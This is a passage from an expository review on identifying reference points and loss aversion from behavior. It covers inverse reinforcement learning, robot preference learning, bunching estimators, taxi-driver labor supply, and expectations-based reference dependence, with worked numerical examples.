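They also fix the two ends of the utility function. If the total can range from 0 to H, they set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. This is harmless because it doesn't change how U ranks gambles. It also preserves any kink. Suppose H = 5 and the agent's reference point for its total is 2, with a slope of 3 below it and 1 above it. Totals of 0, 2 and 5 then have felt values of −6, 0 and 3, which the normalization changes to 0, 3.33 and 5. The slope is now 1.67 below a total of 2 and 0.56 above it, so the kink is in the same place and losses still weigh three times as much as gains. The normalization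 changes only the number assigned to the reference point's felt value, in this case from 0 to 3.33.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer can identify the utility, including that kink, if the observer sees all the best policies in every possible environment, with every possible reward function. Behavior in one environment reveals much less. Suppose the agent above refuses an even chance of 4 or 1 when it can have 2 for sure. Even if we know that λ = 3 and that the utility consists of two straight lines, any reference point between 1.5 and 2.5 explains the refusal.

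These differences matter when the environment changes. If the sure amount rises to 2.6 and the gamble becomes an even chance of 4.6 or 1.6, an agent with a reference point of 2 accepts the gamble, and one with a reference point of 2.4 still refuses. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that two utility functions can both explain a policy perfectly and yet have no best policy in common after the rewards or the effects of actions change. They also give a case where a policy is almost the best possible under one fitting utility function but falls short by at least 1 under another. So even a perfect match in the original environment isn't enough to predict the agent's behavior elsewhere, let alone to locate its reference point.

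They wrote one program to test whether a proposed utility function fits the data and another to search for one that does. To try the programs on people, they asked 15 members of their laboratory which action they would take in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, for each situation and each amount collected so far. For 10 of the 15, the answer depended on the amount collected.

That result is encouraging for recovering a zero from behavior, because an agent that can ignore past winnings also hides its offset, and at least ten of the participants weren't like that. But the sample was small, and the participants only described what they would do; they didn't play for real money. Their answers may also reflect a reference point that moves as winnings accumulate, which would be a problem for the method of comparing horizons.

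On these answers, the search program found a fitting utility function fastest when it took very large steps, with a step size of 100. Lazzati and Metelli explain this partly by the large number of utility functions that fit data from one environment, which made one easy to find. On simulated data from several environments, smaller steps sometimes worked better because fewer functions fitted.

Lazzati and Metelli mention a 2024 preprint by Cao, Wu and Xu that applies utility functions at each stage, in continuous time, and gives sufficient conditions for identifying both the utilities and how the agent discounts the future.

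### Fitting rewards and loss aversion together

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, the most ambitious of the four prospect-theoretic studies, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) learn the rewards and the gain-loss function from the same data. Their robot moves among pedestrians and has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians are unpredictable, the researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and described every outcome by five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, progress toward the goal, smoothness, and the number of collisions.

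Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some judged actions by expected reward, while others followed prospect theory, with λ = 2.25 or a more extreme λ = 3. Their choices were noisy, and they preferred the better action more often when its advantage was larger. One program assumed that users maximize expected reward and estimated only the five feature weights. The other estimated the weights and the parameters of prospect theory together.

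Tung and colleagues measured regret, which is how much value a user loses, by their own standards, when the learned model picks the action. On new scenes, each program did better with the kind of user it assumed. With prospect-theoretic users, the expected-reward program's regret stayed high, while the prospect-theoretic program's regret kept falling as it received more comparisons. This is decent evidence, at least in simulation, that modeling loss aversion and probability weighting together helps a robot make choices such users would like.

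The paper also suggests that the second program can separate what users want from how they respond to risk. That may be true, but the regret doesn't show it, and the paper doesn't compare the estimated weights or λ with their true values. The reference point appears in the formula for the value of an action but not in the list of simulated users' parameters.

### What a missing constant feature assumes

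The reference point deserves particular care here because of how the program represents rewards. The true reward in the experiment is a weighted sum of the five features, with weights of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25. To take some invented feature values, suppose a drive scores 1 for distance, 0.5 for deviation, 0.4 for progress and 0.6 for smoothness, with no collision. Its reward is

0.10 − 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

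With one collision it would be −0.10. If the reference point is 0, the first drive is a gain and the second is a loss.

The weighted sum has no constant term. It therefore gives a reward of exactly zero to an outcome in which every feature is zero, which would be a robot that gets nowhere, keeps no distance from anyone, moves without any smoothness and yet disturbs and hits nobody. Now add a sixth feature that always equals 1, with a weight of b. The gain or loss in an outcome becomes

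(weighted sum of the five features) + b − ρ.

Only b − ρ affects the user's choices, so a program has to fix one of the two to estimate the other.

Leaving out the constant feature sets b to zero. This is harmless as long as ρ remains free, and it is useful because the features then provide the independent scale that an observer needs, and an estimate of ρ would show which outcomes users regard as losses. If the program also sets ρ to zero, it assumes that users draw the line between gains and losses at the odd outcome just described.

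Programmers often subtract each feature's average from its values so that every feature has a mean of zero. This makes no difference to the expected-reward program, because it shifts the value of every action by the same amount. But in a loss-averse model with ρ = 0 and no constant feature, it moves the reference point to an average outcome. If the drive with a reward of 0.15 is average, it is no longer a gain, and every slightly worse drive becomes a loss. The same comparisons from the same users could then lead to different estimates of λ.

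### Why low regret can hide a wrong reference point

We may learn little about ρ and λ from regret, as the gamble from earlier sections shows. The agent chooses between a sure Δ and an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1. Suppose it has ρ = 0 and λ = 3, but a program wrongly infers ρ = −0.5 and λ = 5. If the test uses Δ = −2, 0 and 2, a model with the inferred values makes the right choice every time, so its regret is zero.

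A test at Δ = 0.4, where only the agent refuses, would expose the error, but the regret would be only 0.1 because the agent is already close to indifferent. Errors like this generally cause little regret, because the reference point is inferred from where the agent switches from one choice to the other, and both options are equally good at a switching point. A program could therefore misplace the switching points slightly and still have very low average regret.

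Noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones, because how often a user chooses an option depends on the size of its advantage. The program of Tung and colleagues may therefore have estimated the parameters well. One could test this by giving the simulated users various nonzero reference points, leaving ρ free, and comparing the estimates of ρ and λ with the true values.

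## Estimating the reference point and loss aversion together from economic data

Most of the programs in the last section had a reference point before they processed any data. An economist who studies taxi drivers doesn't have one, because nobody knows in advance whether a driver counts a day's income of $180 as a gain or a loss. The economist has to estimate ρ and λ from the same choices, and an error in one causes an error in the other.

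The familiar gamble shows how large the error can be. An agent with ρ = 0 and λ = 3 refuses an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1 when the sure amount Δ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose an observer sees only the upper switching point, 0.5, and assumes a reference point. If h is the distance from the assumed reference point to the switching point, the observer's estimate is λ = (2 − h)/(1 − h). The correct reference point, 0, gives λ = 3, but assuming −0.25 gives λ = 5 and assuming 0.25 gives λ ≈ 2.3.

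The opposite problem arises when λ is close to 1. At λ = 1 the gain-loss function is just x − ρ, so ρ only adds a constant to felt value and every reference point fits the choices equally well. For slightly larger λ, an observer could recover ρ from unlimited data, but perhaps not from a real dataset. When a noisy agent with λ = 3 faces this gamble, it accepts 69% of the time if all outcomes are gains and 31% of the time if the sure amount is at the reference point. An observer can detect this difference with about a dozen choices at each level. With λ = 1.1 the percentages are 69% and 67%, and the observer would need more than 5,000 choices at each level.

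Tu (2005), in *Empirical Analysis of Time Preferences and Risk Aversion*, estimated reference points and loss aversion together, using a Dutch household survey from 1997 to 2002 that asked people about delaying or speeding up payments. The average loss-aversion coefficient λ was about 2. Tu also describes how the interpretation of a choice depends on the reference point. The U.S. Department of Defense offered departing personnel a lump sum or an annuity, and their choices implied that the vast majority discounted the future by at least 18% a year. People usually discount a gain more heavily when it is delayed than when it is sped up. Tu therefore concludes that most of the personnel used the lump sum as their reference point and saw the annuity as a delay. However, very impatient people would have made the same choice, so the conclusion depends on knowing how impatient the personnel were.

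### What λ means when gains and losses curve differently

So far, gains and losses have shared an exponent α. If losses have their own exponent β, a loss of size z weighs

λz^β / z^α = λz^(β−α)

times as much as a gain of the same size. This ratio now depends on z, and λ is only its value at z = 1. What counts as 1 depends on the unit of money.

Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*, examine this problem using data from 384 farmers in central Ghana. Each farmer made 32 choices between gambles with gains and losses of up to 1,000 cedis, roughly a year's income. On average, the exponent was 0.50 for gains and 0.70 for losses, and λ was 0.76 when amounts were measured in hundreds of cedis.

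For a farmer with these values, a loss of 100 cedis weighs 0.76 times as much as a gain of 100, but a loss of 1,000 weighs 1.20 times as much as a gain of 1,000. A loss and a gain of the same size weigh equally at about 390 cedis. The same farmer's λ is 0.30 if we write the amounts in single cedis and 1.20 if we write them in thousands. Changing the unit doesn't change what the farmer chooses or where the kink is.

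To report a single number, researchers need a rule, called a normalization, for where to compare the two sides. The table applies several of these rules to this farmer.

| Normalization | Result for the farmer |
|---|---|
| Felt loss divided by felt gain at one unit of money, as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula | 0.76 in hundreds of cedis, 0.30 in cedis |
| Felt loss divided by felt gain at a stated amount | 0.76 at 100 cedis, 1.20 at 1,000 cedis |
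| Slope for losses divided by slope for gains at a stated amount | 1.06 at 100 cedis, 1.69 at 1,000 cedis |
| The same ratio of slopes immediately around the reference point (Köbberling and Wakker) | 0 |

Köbberling and Wakker's index has the advantage of measuring the kink itself. With power functions it works only if the exponents are equal, because otherwise the ratio of slopes goes to zero or infinity as outcomes approach the reference point. It works better with exponential functions, whose slopes at the reference point are finite. Balcombe and colleagues object that it still describes the utility function only very near the reference point. Suppose losses have a slope of 1 for the first hundredth of a cent and 2 after that, while gains have a slope of 1 throughout. The index is 1, although for any practical purpose the agent behaves as if it were 2.

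Other definitions require a loss-averse agent to meet a condition across all amounts. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, study a definition that requires the agent to refuse every fair gamble between one gain and one loss. An agent with diminishing sensitivity can fail this requirement. With λ = 2 and a shared exponent of 0.5, a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9 is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.3, so the agent accepts this fair gamble despite the kink in its value function. The agent is loss-averse under Köbberling and Wakker's definition but not under this one.

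Many researchers avoid the dependence on units by assuming equal exponents. The Ghanaian data don't support that assumption, since the model with unequal exponents was better by odds of about a billion to one. Balcombe and colleagues instead propose to average over sizes:

Λ = exp ∫ f(z) ln λ(z) dz,

where λ(z) is the ratio at size z and f gives more weight to the amounts that matter in people's lives. Their weights follow a gamma distribution, which has a single peak and a long right tail. They put the peak at 100 cedis and tried three means:

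| Mean of the weights | Average Λ | Share of farmers with Λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cedis | 0.92 | 18% |
| 1,000 cedis (preferred) | 1.06 | 71% |
| 2,000 cedis | 1.21 | 95% |

Whether most of these farmers are loss-averse therefore depends on the researcher's weights. For power functions, ln λ(z) is linear in ln z, so Λ equals λ at a single amount, the weighted geometric mean of the amounts. We calculate that this is about 600 cedis for the preferred weights, so a researcher could give the same information more simply by reporting λ at 600 cedis.

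The formula for the gain-loss function affects the estimate of Λ even more than the weights do. With exponential functions and the same preferred weights, the average Λ is 2.08 instead of 1.06, although that model fits worse. The farmers also never had to pay their losses. If the choice drawn for payment ended in a loss, they received nothing for it, which may have reduced the weight they gave to losses.

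Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, measure felt value for gains and losses directly from choices, without assuming a formula for it. The researcher still has to choose the amounts at which to compare gains and losses. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, warn that studies in which loss aversion vanishes for small stakes may have confused it with diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) uses a more flexible gain-loss function that can describe people who seek risk when the stakes are low.

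### How a kink makes people bunch

Loss aversion can also show up without any gambles. When people choose how much effort to make, a kink in felt value leads many of them to stop at the same point. Economists look for the resulting cluster of identical outcomes, which they call bunching.

Suppose people differ in ability n, and earning x takes effort that costs a person x²/(2n). The last dollar then costs x/n. It has a felt value of λ if the person is below the reference point and 1 if the person is above it. Everyone continues until the next dollar costs more than it is worth. With ρ = 10 and λ = 2:

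- A person with an ability of 4 stops at 8, where the last dollar costs 2.
- A person with an ability of 12 stops at 12, where the last dollar costs 1.
- A person with an ability of 7 reaches 10, because each dollar up to there is worth 2 and costs at most 1.43. The next dollar is worth only 1, so this person stops at exactly 10.

The same happens to everyone with an ability between 5 and 10, so earnings have a spike at 10 even if abilities are spread smoothly across the population.

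*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) lists applications of the method beyond earnings, to electricity demand, charitable giving and marathon finishing times (Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu, 2017). A runner whose goal is four hours may sprint to finish in 3:59 but see little reason to sprint for 3:54. Rees-Jones has studied a similar possibility in tax filing. People may regard owing money as a loss and a refund as a gain, which would put the reference point at a balance of zero and lead them to look harder for deductions while they still owed something.

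A spike at 10 shows that the reference point is 10, if nothing else attracts people to that number, because the kink itself makes them stop there. Rees-Jones and Wang's contour test with displayed goals allowed the curve to have any shape, so it couldn't distinguish a goal from the goal minus $1.

### Why the size of the bunch doesn't reveal λ

The size of the bunch depends on both the strength of the kink and how many people have abilities in the affected range. The observer can't see abilities, so a bigger bunch doesn't necessarily mean a stronger kink.

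Suppose 35% of people earn exactly 10. If λ = 2, someone who earns 8 has an ability of 4, and the people who earn 10 have abilities between 5 and 10. If λ = 4, someone who earns 8 has an ability of 2, and the people who earn 10 have abilities between 2.5 and 10. For any λ above 1, we can choose a smooth distribution of abilities that produces exactly the observed earnings. Even λ = 1.01 fits if we're willing to believe that 35% of people have abilities between 9.9 and 10.

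Economists first met this problem with taxes. When the tax rate rises at some income, people bunch there, and in 2010 Emmanuel Saez used the size of the bunch to estimate how strongly income responds to taxes. Sören Blomquist and Whitney Newey later proved that economists can't determine the strength of the response from the bunch if the distribution of abilities can have any smooth shape. Leonard Goff writes in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* that a bunch is still compelling evidence of some response, provided that people would have spread out smoothly without the kink.

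Loss aversion adds a second unknown. The cost function in the example makes people double their earnings when each dollar is worth twice as much to them. More generally, earnings might grow by a factor of 2^ε, where ε is the elasticity of effort. The people in the bunch then have abilities from ρ/λ^ε to ρ, a range whose width in logarithms is

ln ρ − ln(ρ/λ^ε) = ε ln λ.

A width of 0.7 could mean ε = 1 and λ = 2, or ε = 0.5 and λ = 4. In the tax problem, the law gives the tax rates on both sides of the kink, so the width would be enough to find ε. For a kink in felt value, nobody knows the slopes, so even someone who knew every person's ability would need a separate estimate of ε to find λ.

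### Bounds and covariates

Researchers can learn more about λ if they restrict the distribution of abilities. Suppose ε = 1 and each 10% step in earnings on either side of the bunch contains 5% of people. If the steps hidden inside the bunch also contain 5% each, a bunch of 35% of people covers seven steps. This gives a width of about 0.7 and a λ of about 2.

If the share of people can change by up to half a percentage point from one step to the next, the hidden steps could hold somewhat more or fewer people, so λ could be anywhere from 1.84 to 2.47. If the share can change by up to a full percentage point per step, λ is at least 1.73 but has no upper limit, because the share could fall to zero partway through and any number of empty steps could follow.

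Bertanha and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for taxes. They also propose two methods that use people's observed characteristics to explain part of the variation in ability, so that less of it has to be assumed. One method treats the ability of each person in the bunch as known only to within a range, and fits a bell curve to each group of people with the same characteristics. The individual curves needn't be right, provided they combine into the right overall distribution.

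The choice of method changes the results considerably. For self-employed married people near a kink in a large U.S. tax credit, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77, the method with covariates gives 0.55, and the lower bound under a conservative limit on the distribution is 0.48. The optimal top tax rate would be 37% with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% with an elasticity of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the estimates depend much less on the method. Bertanha and colleagues recommend trying all available methods, since which assumption about the hidden abilities is right cannot be determined from data.

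Goff uses a different restriction, which rules out sharp humps and dips in the distribution, and tests it on a comparison group such as taxpayers before the kink existed. In 27 published papers, the restriction usually held. Assuming only that the distribution slopes downward gives a lower bound on the response but no upper bound. These approaches would also work for loss aversion, but a comparison group is harder to find. Governments introduce and repeal tax thresholds, so researchers can observe taxpayers without the kink, but it is hard to find marathon runners who don't see four hours as a round number.

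A bunch doesn't prove that the gain-loss function has a kink. Suppose the agents in the example have λ = 1, but reaching 10 gives them a one-time satisfaction worth 0.5. Everyone with an ability between 7.3 and 10 then stops at exactly 10. Unlike a kink, this jump in felt value leaves a visible gap, with nobody earning between 7.3 and 10. Economists call such a jump in a tax schedule a notch, and Bertanha and colleagues show that the empty range makes it possible to determine the elasticity without restricting the shape of the distribution. In real data, people miss their targets by small amounts, which partly fills the gap and spreads out the spike.

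The objection therefore weakens estimates of λ much more than estimates of the reference point's location. But the method works only if many people share a reference point. If every taxi driver has a different target, or a new one each day, the combined data may not contain a spike.

### Taxi drivers and their targets

Taxi drivers interest economists because many choose when to stop working. In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. A standard labor supply model predicts the opposite unless extra income makes people want much more leisure. Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers aim for a certain income each day.

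A kink could produce this behavior. Suppose a driver has a target of $200 and λ = 2, so that a dollar is worth 2 units of utility below the target and 1 unit above it. After h hours of work, another hour has a disutility of 3.5 × h units. At $20 an hour, the driver reaches the target after 10 hours. Another hour would then have a disutility of 35, which is less than the 40 units an hour's income was worth below the target but more than the 20 it is worth above, so the driver stops. At $25 an hour, the driver reaches the target after 8 hours and stops there for the same reason. A driver without loss aversion would work 5.7 hours at $20 an hour and 7.1 hours at $25.

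Henry Farber collected new data on 21 New York drivers, covering 584 shifts between 1999 and 2001. In papers from 2005 and 2008, Farber estimated the drivers' income targets along with the rest of the model. The model with targets fitted better than an ordinary one, but the estimated targets were unstable, so Farber doubted that the model was useful. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used the same data but gave drivers a target for hours as well as income. They calculated both targets from sample averages instead of estimating them. This removed the instability, and the model seemed to explain the drivers' behavior well.

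The meaning of λ also depends on their model, which gives weight 1 − η to ordinary utility and η to gains and losses measured in that utility. Another dollar therefore counts 1 − η + ηλ times as much below the income target as above it, and an hour beyond the hours target counts more by the same factor. A factor of 2 could come from η = 1 and λ = 2, or from η = 0.5 and λ = 3. Even if the targets are known, these choices can identify only the factor, not η and λ separately.

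*Meaningful Theorems* (Blow and Crawford, 2024) describes how later studies didn't settle the matter. In 2015, Farber found evidence of reference points in a much larger dataset but still concluded that income targets were not important for drivers' daily decisions. In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô replicated Crawford and Meng's main findings using comparable data. Alec Brandon and colleagues then gave random windfalls to Lyft drivers in four American cities and found no statistically significant effect on when the drivers stopped working.

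A windfall is a common shift because it adds the same amount to drivers' income however long they work. If drivers counted it toward a fixed daily target, some should have stopped earlier. The result could mean that they have no income target, that the target rose with the windfall, or that they kept the windfall in a separate mental account. The study's findings suggest the last explanation for most drivers.

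### When reference points can explain anything

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Blow and Crawford (2026) examine what the theory still implies without its usual formulas. Crawford is a party to the dispute about the drivers, but the two main results are theorems and don't depend on which side is right.

The first theorem is that if the researcher can choose a different reference point for every observation, the theory fits any data on what people buy or how long they work. The proof sets each reference point equal to what the person actually chose. Suppose hourly pay varies between $18 and $25, and a driver values an hour of leisure at $18 when it is a gain and at $25 when it is a loss. On a day that pays $20 an hour, the driver stops after 6 hours. If 6 hours was also the reference point, working one more hour would bring in $20 but give up leisure worth $25,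 while working one hour less would lose $20 and gain leisure worth only $18. So 6 hours was the best choice, and the same argument would work for 3 hours or 13. A λ of about 1.4 (25/18) is therefore enough to explain any number of hours at any wage in this range.

This may be why Farber's targets were unstable. If the theory can fit almost anything, estimates of the targets depend heavily on the researcher's further assumptions about them. Blow and Crawford therefore require reference points to be "modelable", meaning that the available data can predict them precisely.

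Their second theorem shows that the theory needs constant sensitivity as well as predictable reference points. A driver's targets divide all combinations of income and hours into four regions, according to whether each is above or below its target. Under constant sensitivity, the driver's preferences may differ between regions, but within a region they don't depend on how far away the targets are. Diminishing sensitivity generally violates this condition. Without constant sensitivity, the only data that can contradict the theory are inconsistent choices on days with exactly the same reference point, because across those days the driver has fixed preferences, like an ordinary agent.

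This last point matters for recovering a zero because, if a driver's target never changes, a kink at $200 is simply a feature of the driver's utility for money. Reference-point theory then adds nothing that data of this kind could test. To show that the kink comes from a reference point, the researcher needs the target to move in a known way. The theorems concern choices along a straight budget line, such as trading hours for income at a fixed wage. Experiments with other choices can reveal more, so the theorems don't undermine the method of shifting gambles.

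Blow and Crawford then reanalyzed Farber's data one driver at a time. They first checked whether each driver ever chose one combination of hours and earnings over another on one day and reversed that choice on a different day, when both combinations were available on both days. Only 7 of the 21 drivers never did this, and most of those had few recorded shifts. The check depends on how the wage is defined. Blow and Crawford used earnings per hour of driving and treated time spent waiting for passengers as a fixed cost. If they had included waiting time in the hours, every driver would have passed regardless of their choices.

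Models with targets are more flexible, so they fit at least as well as models without them. To correct for this, Blow and Crawford scored each model by how close it came to fitting a driver's choices, minus the probability that it would fit random choices. A model that fits perfectly but would also fit 90% of random choices scores only 0.1.

With targets for both income and hours, calculated from each driver's average on other days, the reference-point model scored higher than the ordinary model for six drivers and lower for eight. The other seven drivers had so many shifts that no random dataset fitted either model, so the scores couldn't distinguish between the models. Several of the eight drivers for whom the reference-point model scored lower had ten or fewer shifts, which makes it easy for an ordinary model to fit by chance. Eight drivers had enough shifts to be informative but few enough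 for the comparison to be computable, and the reference-point model scored higher for five of them and lower for three.

The average advantage across all drivers was 0.029, far from statistically significant (p = 0.58). It was 0.051 with only an hours target and −0.010 with only an income target, and neither was significant. Blow and Crawford conclude that hours targets matter more than income targets, but these differences only weakly support that. The evidence better fits their more cautious conclusion that drivers differ and that nobody should rule out reference points in advance.

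None of this work recovers a reference point from behavior. Farber tried to, but his estimates were unstable. The later analyses calculated the targets first and then tested whether those targets helped explain the drivers' hours.

### Bids that reveal both value and loss aversion

A theory of the reference point can be more useful in an experiment designed around it. Banerji and Gupta (2014), in *Detection, Identification, and Estimation of Loss Aversion*, changed a standard method for measuring what people would pay for an object. In the standard version, a person names a bid, the experimenter draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the bid. Someone with ordinary preferences should bid what the object is worth to them. Banerji and Gupta added a way to lower the chance of winning at any given bid.

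They assume that people's reference points are their expectations. A simplified version of our own, in which people are loss-averse about the object but not about money, shows why this helps. Suppose the object is worth θ to a bidder who expects to win it with probability p. The bidder compares what happens with what might have happened. Winning feels like a gain of θ to the extent that the bidder expected not to win, and not winning feels like a loss of λθ to the extent that the bidder expected to win. Each comparison has a weight of p(1 − p), so together they are worth

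p(1 − p)θ − p(1 − p)λθ = −(λ − 1)p(1 − p)θ.

Adding the ordinary value pθ and subtracting the expected payment gives the bidder's total. Raising the bid slightly raises p and adds purchases at a price equal to the bid. At the best bid b, the extra value just covers that price:

b = θ[1 − (λ − 1)(1 − 2p)].

If λ = 1, the bid is θ whatever the chance of winning. If λ is above 1, a lower chance of winning leads to a lower bid. Suppose a person bids $9 when this gives a 40% chance of winning, and $7 when the experimenter's change reduces the chance to 20%. The two equations are

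θ[1 − 0.2(λ − 1)] = 9 and θ[1 − 0.6(λ − 1)] = 7,

and their only solution is θ = 10 and λ = 1.5. An observer who took the $9 bid at face value would underestimate what the object is worth to this person.

Banerji and Gupta prove more generally that, in their own design, the distribution of bids uniquely determines both the distribution of values and λ. In their experiment, people did bid less when the chance of winning fell. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Auction Bids Betray Expectations-Based Reference Dependent Preferences?*, points out that this would not happen if people measured gains and losses from the status quo, so the experiment also tests the assumption about the reference point. At the levels of loss aversion Banerji and Gupta estimate, the standard method may seriously misjudge what people would pay.

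The bids identify θ, the difference between having the object and not having it. If the experimenter also promised every bidder $5, win or lose, each bidder's expectations would rise by $5 along with the outcomes, and the bids would stay the same. The theory that makes λ measurable here therefore also implies that the offset can't be recovered from the bids.

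## Reference points that follow expectations or past rewards

A promised $5 would not change the bids in the last section, because the bidders would come to expect the money. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007) sets out the theory behind this result for gambles over money. The theory is that people feel gains and losses relative to what they recently expected to get.

Expectations are often uncertain, so the reference point in this theory is a probability distribution. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 experiences it partly as a gain over $0 and partly as a loss relative to $100. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly forecast what will happen, including their own choices, and don't overweight or underweight probabilities.

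For modest amounts, where intrinsic utility is nearly a straight line, getting x after expecting y is worth

x + ηv(x − y),

where η is the weight of gains and losses. We again let v have slope 1 for gains and λ for losses. To value an option, the person averages this over every combination of what might happen and what they expected.

### Why the offset cancels

Suppose the agent chooses between a sure Δ and an even chance of Δ + 2 or Δ − 1, and commits early enough to expect whatever it has chosen. If it picks the sure amount, it expects Δ and gets Δ. There is no gain or loss, so the option is worth Δ.

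If it picks the gamble, it gets Δ + 0.5 on average. Half the time, the outcome matches the one it is compared with. A quarter of the comparisons set Δ + 2 against an expected Δ − 1, a gain of 3, and another quarter do the reverse, a loss of 3. Together these are worth

¼ × 3η − ¼ × 3ηλ = −0.75η(λ − 1).

The gamble's advantage over the sure amount is therefore

0.5 − 0.75η(λ − 1)

at every Δ. With a fixed reference point, this advantage traced a V with its lowest point at ρ. Here it is a flat line. If η = 1, the agent accepts the gamble at every level when λ is below 1.67 and refuses it at every level when λ is above 1.67, so shifting the payoffs can't reveal an offset.

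The same happens with any gamble F. Kőszegi and Rabin show that its worth to someone who expects it is

E[F] − ½η(λ − 1)S(F),

where S(F) is the average distance between two independent draws from the gamble. Every possible gain from comparing one outcome with another comes with an equally likely loss of the same size, so only the extra weight of losses remains. Adding a constant to all outcomes raises E[F] by that constant and leaves S(F) alone.

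As in Crawford and Meng's model of taxi drivers, these choices reveal only the product η(λ − 1). An agent with η = 1 and λ = 3 makes the same choices as one with η = 0.5 and λ = 5.

A large product can make the agent refuse a chance of winning money even when it has nothing to lose. If the product is 2, a 10% chance of winning $100 is worth 10 − ½ × 2 × 18 = −8. Kőszegi and Rabin compare this to a prisoner for whom a small chance of release makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also warn that people may not foresee how hope will change their feelings, in which case they would take the chance.

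### Choices that come as a surprise

People often know that a choice is coming but make it at the last moment, when their expectations are already set. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that such a person picks the best plan that they would actually carry out. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 2.5. If the agent plans to take the sure amount, the gamble is an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1 relative to that amount, and its advantage is 0.5 + 1 − 1.25 = 0.25. The agent would therefore abandon that plan, and the only plan it would carry out is to gamble. If it could commit early, it would refuse the gamble, whose advantage would be 0.5 − 0.75 × 1.5 = −0.625. Timing reverses the decision at every Δ, so neither version reveals an offset.

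An unexpected choice is different, because the reference point can't adjust to it. Suppose an agent with η = 1 and λ = 4 is sure it will receive 10, and an experimenter then surprises it with the choice between Δ and the gamble. The V returns, and the agent refuses the gamble only when Δ is within ⅓ of 10. If it had expected the choice, it would have refused the gamble at every value of Δ. An observer can find out what the agent expected by surprising it with different values of Δ.

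A more familiar example is someone who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If they expected to pay nothing, every outcome is a loss or no change, and diminishing sensitivity leads them to take the risk. If they expected to pay the $55, the premium doesn't feel like a loss, and going without insurance is an even chance of losing $45 or gaining $55. With losses weighing twice as much as gains, they buy the insurance.

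Surprises are less informative when the person had no definite expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate that a hypothetical person with about $1 million would pay $9.17 to avoid an unexpected even chance of gaining or losing $100 if they had expected to have exactly $1 million. The person would pay only $0.27 if their expectations were spread evenly over $1,000 on either side, and $0.02 if they were spread over $10,000. When expectations are spread widely, a small gamble hardly changes how much of the expected range lies above or below the outcome, so the kink has almost no effect.

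Surprise choices also separate η from λ. Suppose someone who expects a sure amount is unexpectedly offered a gamble that would add or subtract $1. With η = 1 and λ = 3, they are indifferent if the probability of winning is 67%, whereas with η = 0.5 and λ = 5 it must be 70%. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that a combination of early commitments and surprises determines the person's whole utility function, except for the scale and constant of intrinsic utility. The constant is again the offset, so a surprise choice can show where an expectation lies only on an outcome scale that is already known.

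### Reference points that follow past rewards

The theory leaves open how long someone must hold an expectation before it sets the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that someone who learns five minutes in advance that a long-awaited $100 isn't coming will believe the news at once but still feel the loss when the money fails to arrive. The reference point can therefore lag behind beliefs.

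A simple way to model a lag is to let the reference point move part of the way toward each reward:

ρ_next = ρ + κ(r − ρ).

Here κ is the speed of adaptation. If κ = 0, the reference point never moves, and if κ = 1, it is always the previous reward. Suppose every reward rises by c from some step onward. After n further rewards, the reference point has risen by c[1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ], so the part of the shift that the agent still feels is

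c(1 − κ)ⁿ.

With κ = 0.2, 80% of the effect remains after one step, 33% after five and 11% after ten.

The earlier agent with λ = 3 cares only about gains and losses, and it refuses the gamble when the sure amount is within 0.5 of its reference point. Suppose it has received 10 at every step for a long time, so its reference point ρ is 10 and it refuses the gamble around 10. The experimenter now raises the payment to 15 and occasionally offers the gamble around 15. We assume the agent doesn't plan for its own adaptation.

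| Payments since the shift | Reference point | Distance from the sure 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Accepts |
| 5 | 13.36 | 1.64 | Accepts |
| 10 | 14.46 | 0.54 | Accepts |
| 11 | 14.57 | 0.43 | Refuses |
| 20 | 14.94 | 0.06 | Refuses |

An observer who arrives after 20 payments sees the same refusal as before the shift, but one who watches throughout learns how fast the agent adapts. If that observer knows that the agent refuses within 0.5 of its reference point, and the refusal returns after exactly 11 payments, then κ is between 0.19 and 0.21.

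Even the observer who watches throughout detects only a change in the offset. Suppose the offset was there from the start, and the starting reference point was higher by the same amount. Then

(ρ + c) + κ[(r + c) − (ρ + c)] = ρ_next + c,

so the reference point stays exactly c higher at every later step, and the agent's behavior never differs. An early choice can reveal an offset only if the observer knows where the reference point began, just as a learner's early choices could reveal one only if the observer knew its starting estimates.

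### How quickly taxi drivers adapt

The best field evidence on the speed of adaptation comes from New York taxi drivers. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) uses records of every taxi fare in the city in 2013, more than 170 million trips, to test how the timing of a driver's earnings affects the decision to stop work. If drivers had a fixed daily income target, timing wouldn't matter, because a dollar earned in the morning would bring them as close to the target as a dollar earned in the afternoon.

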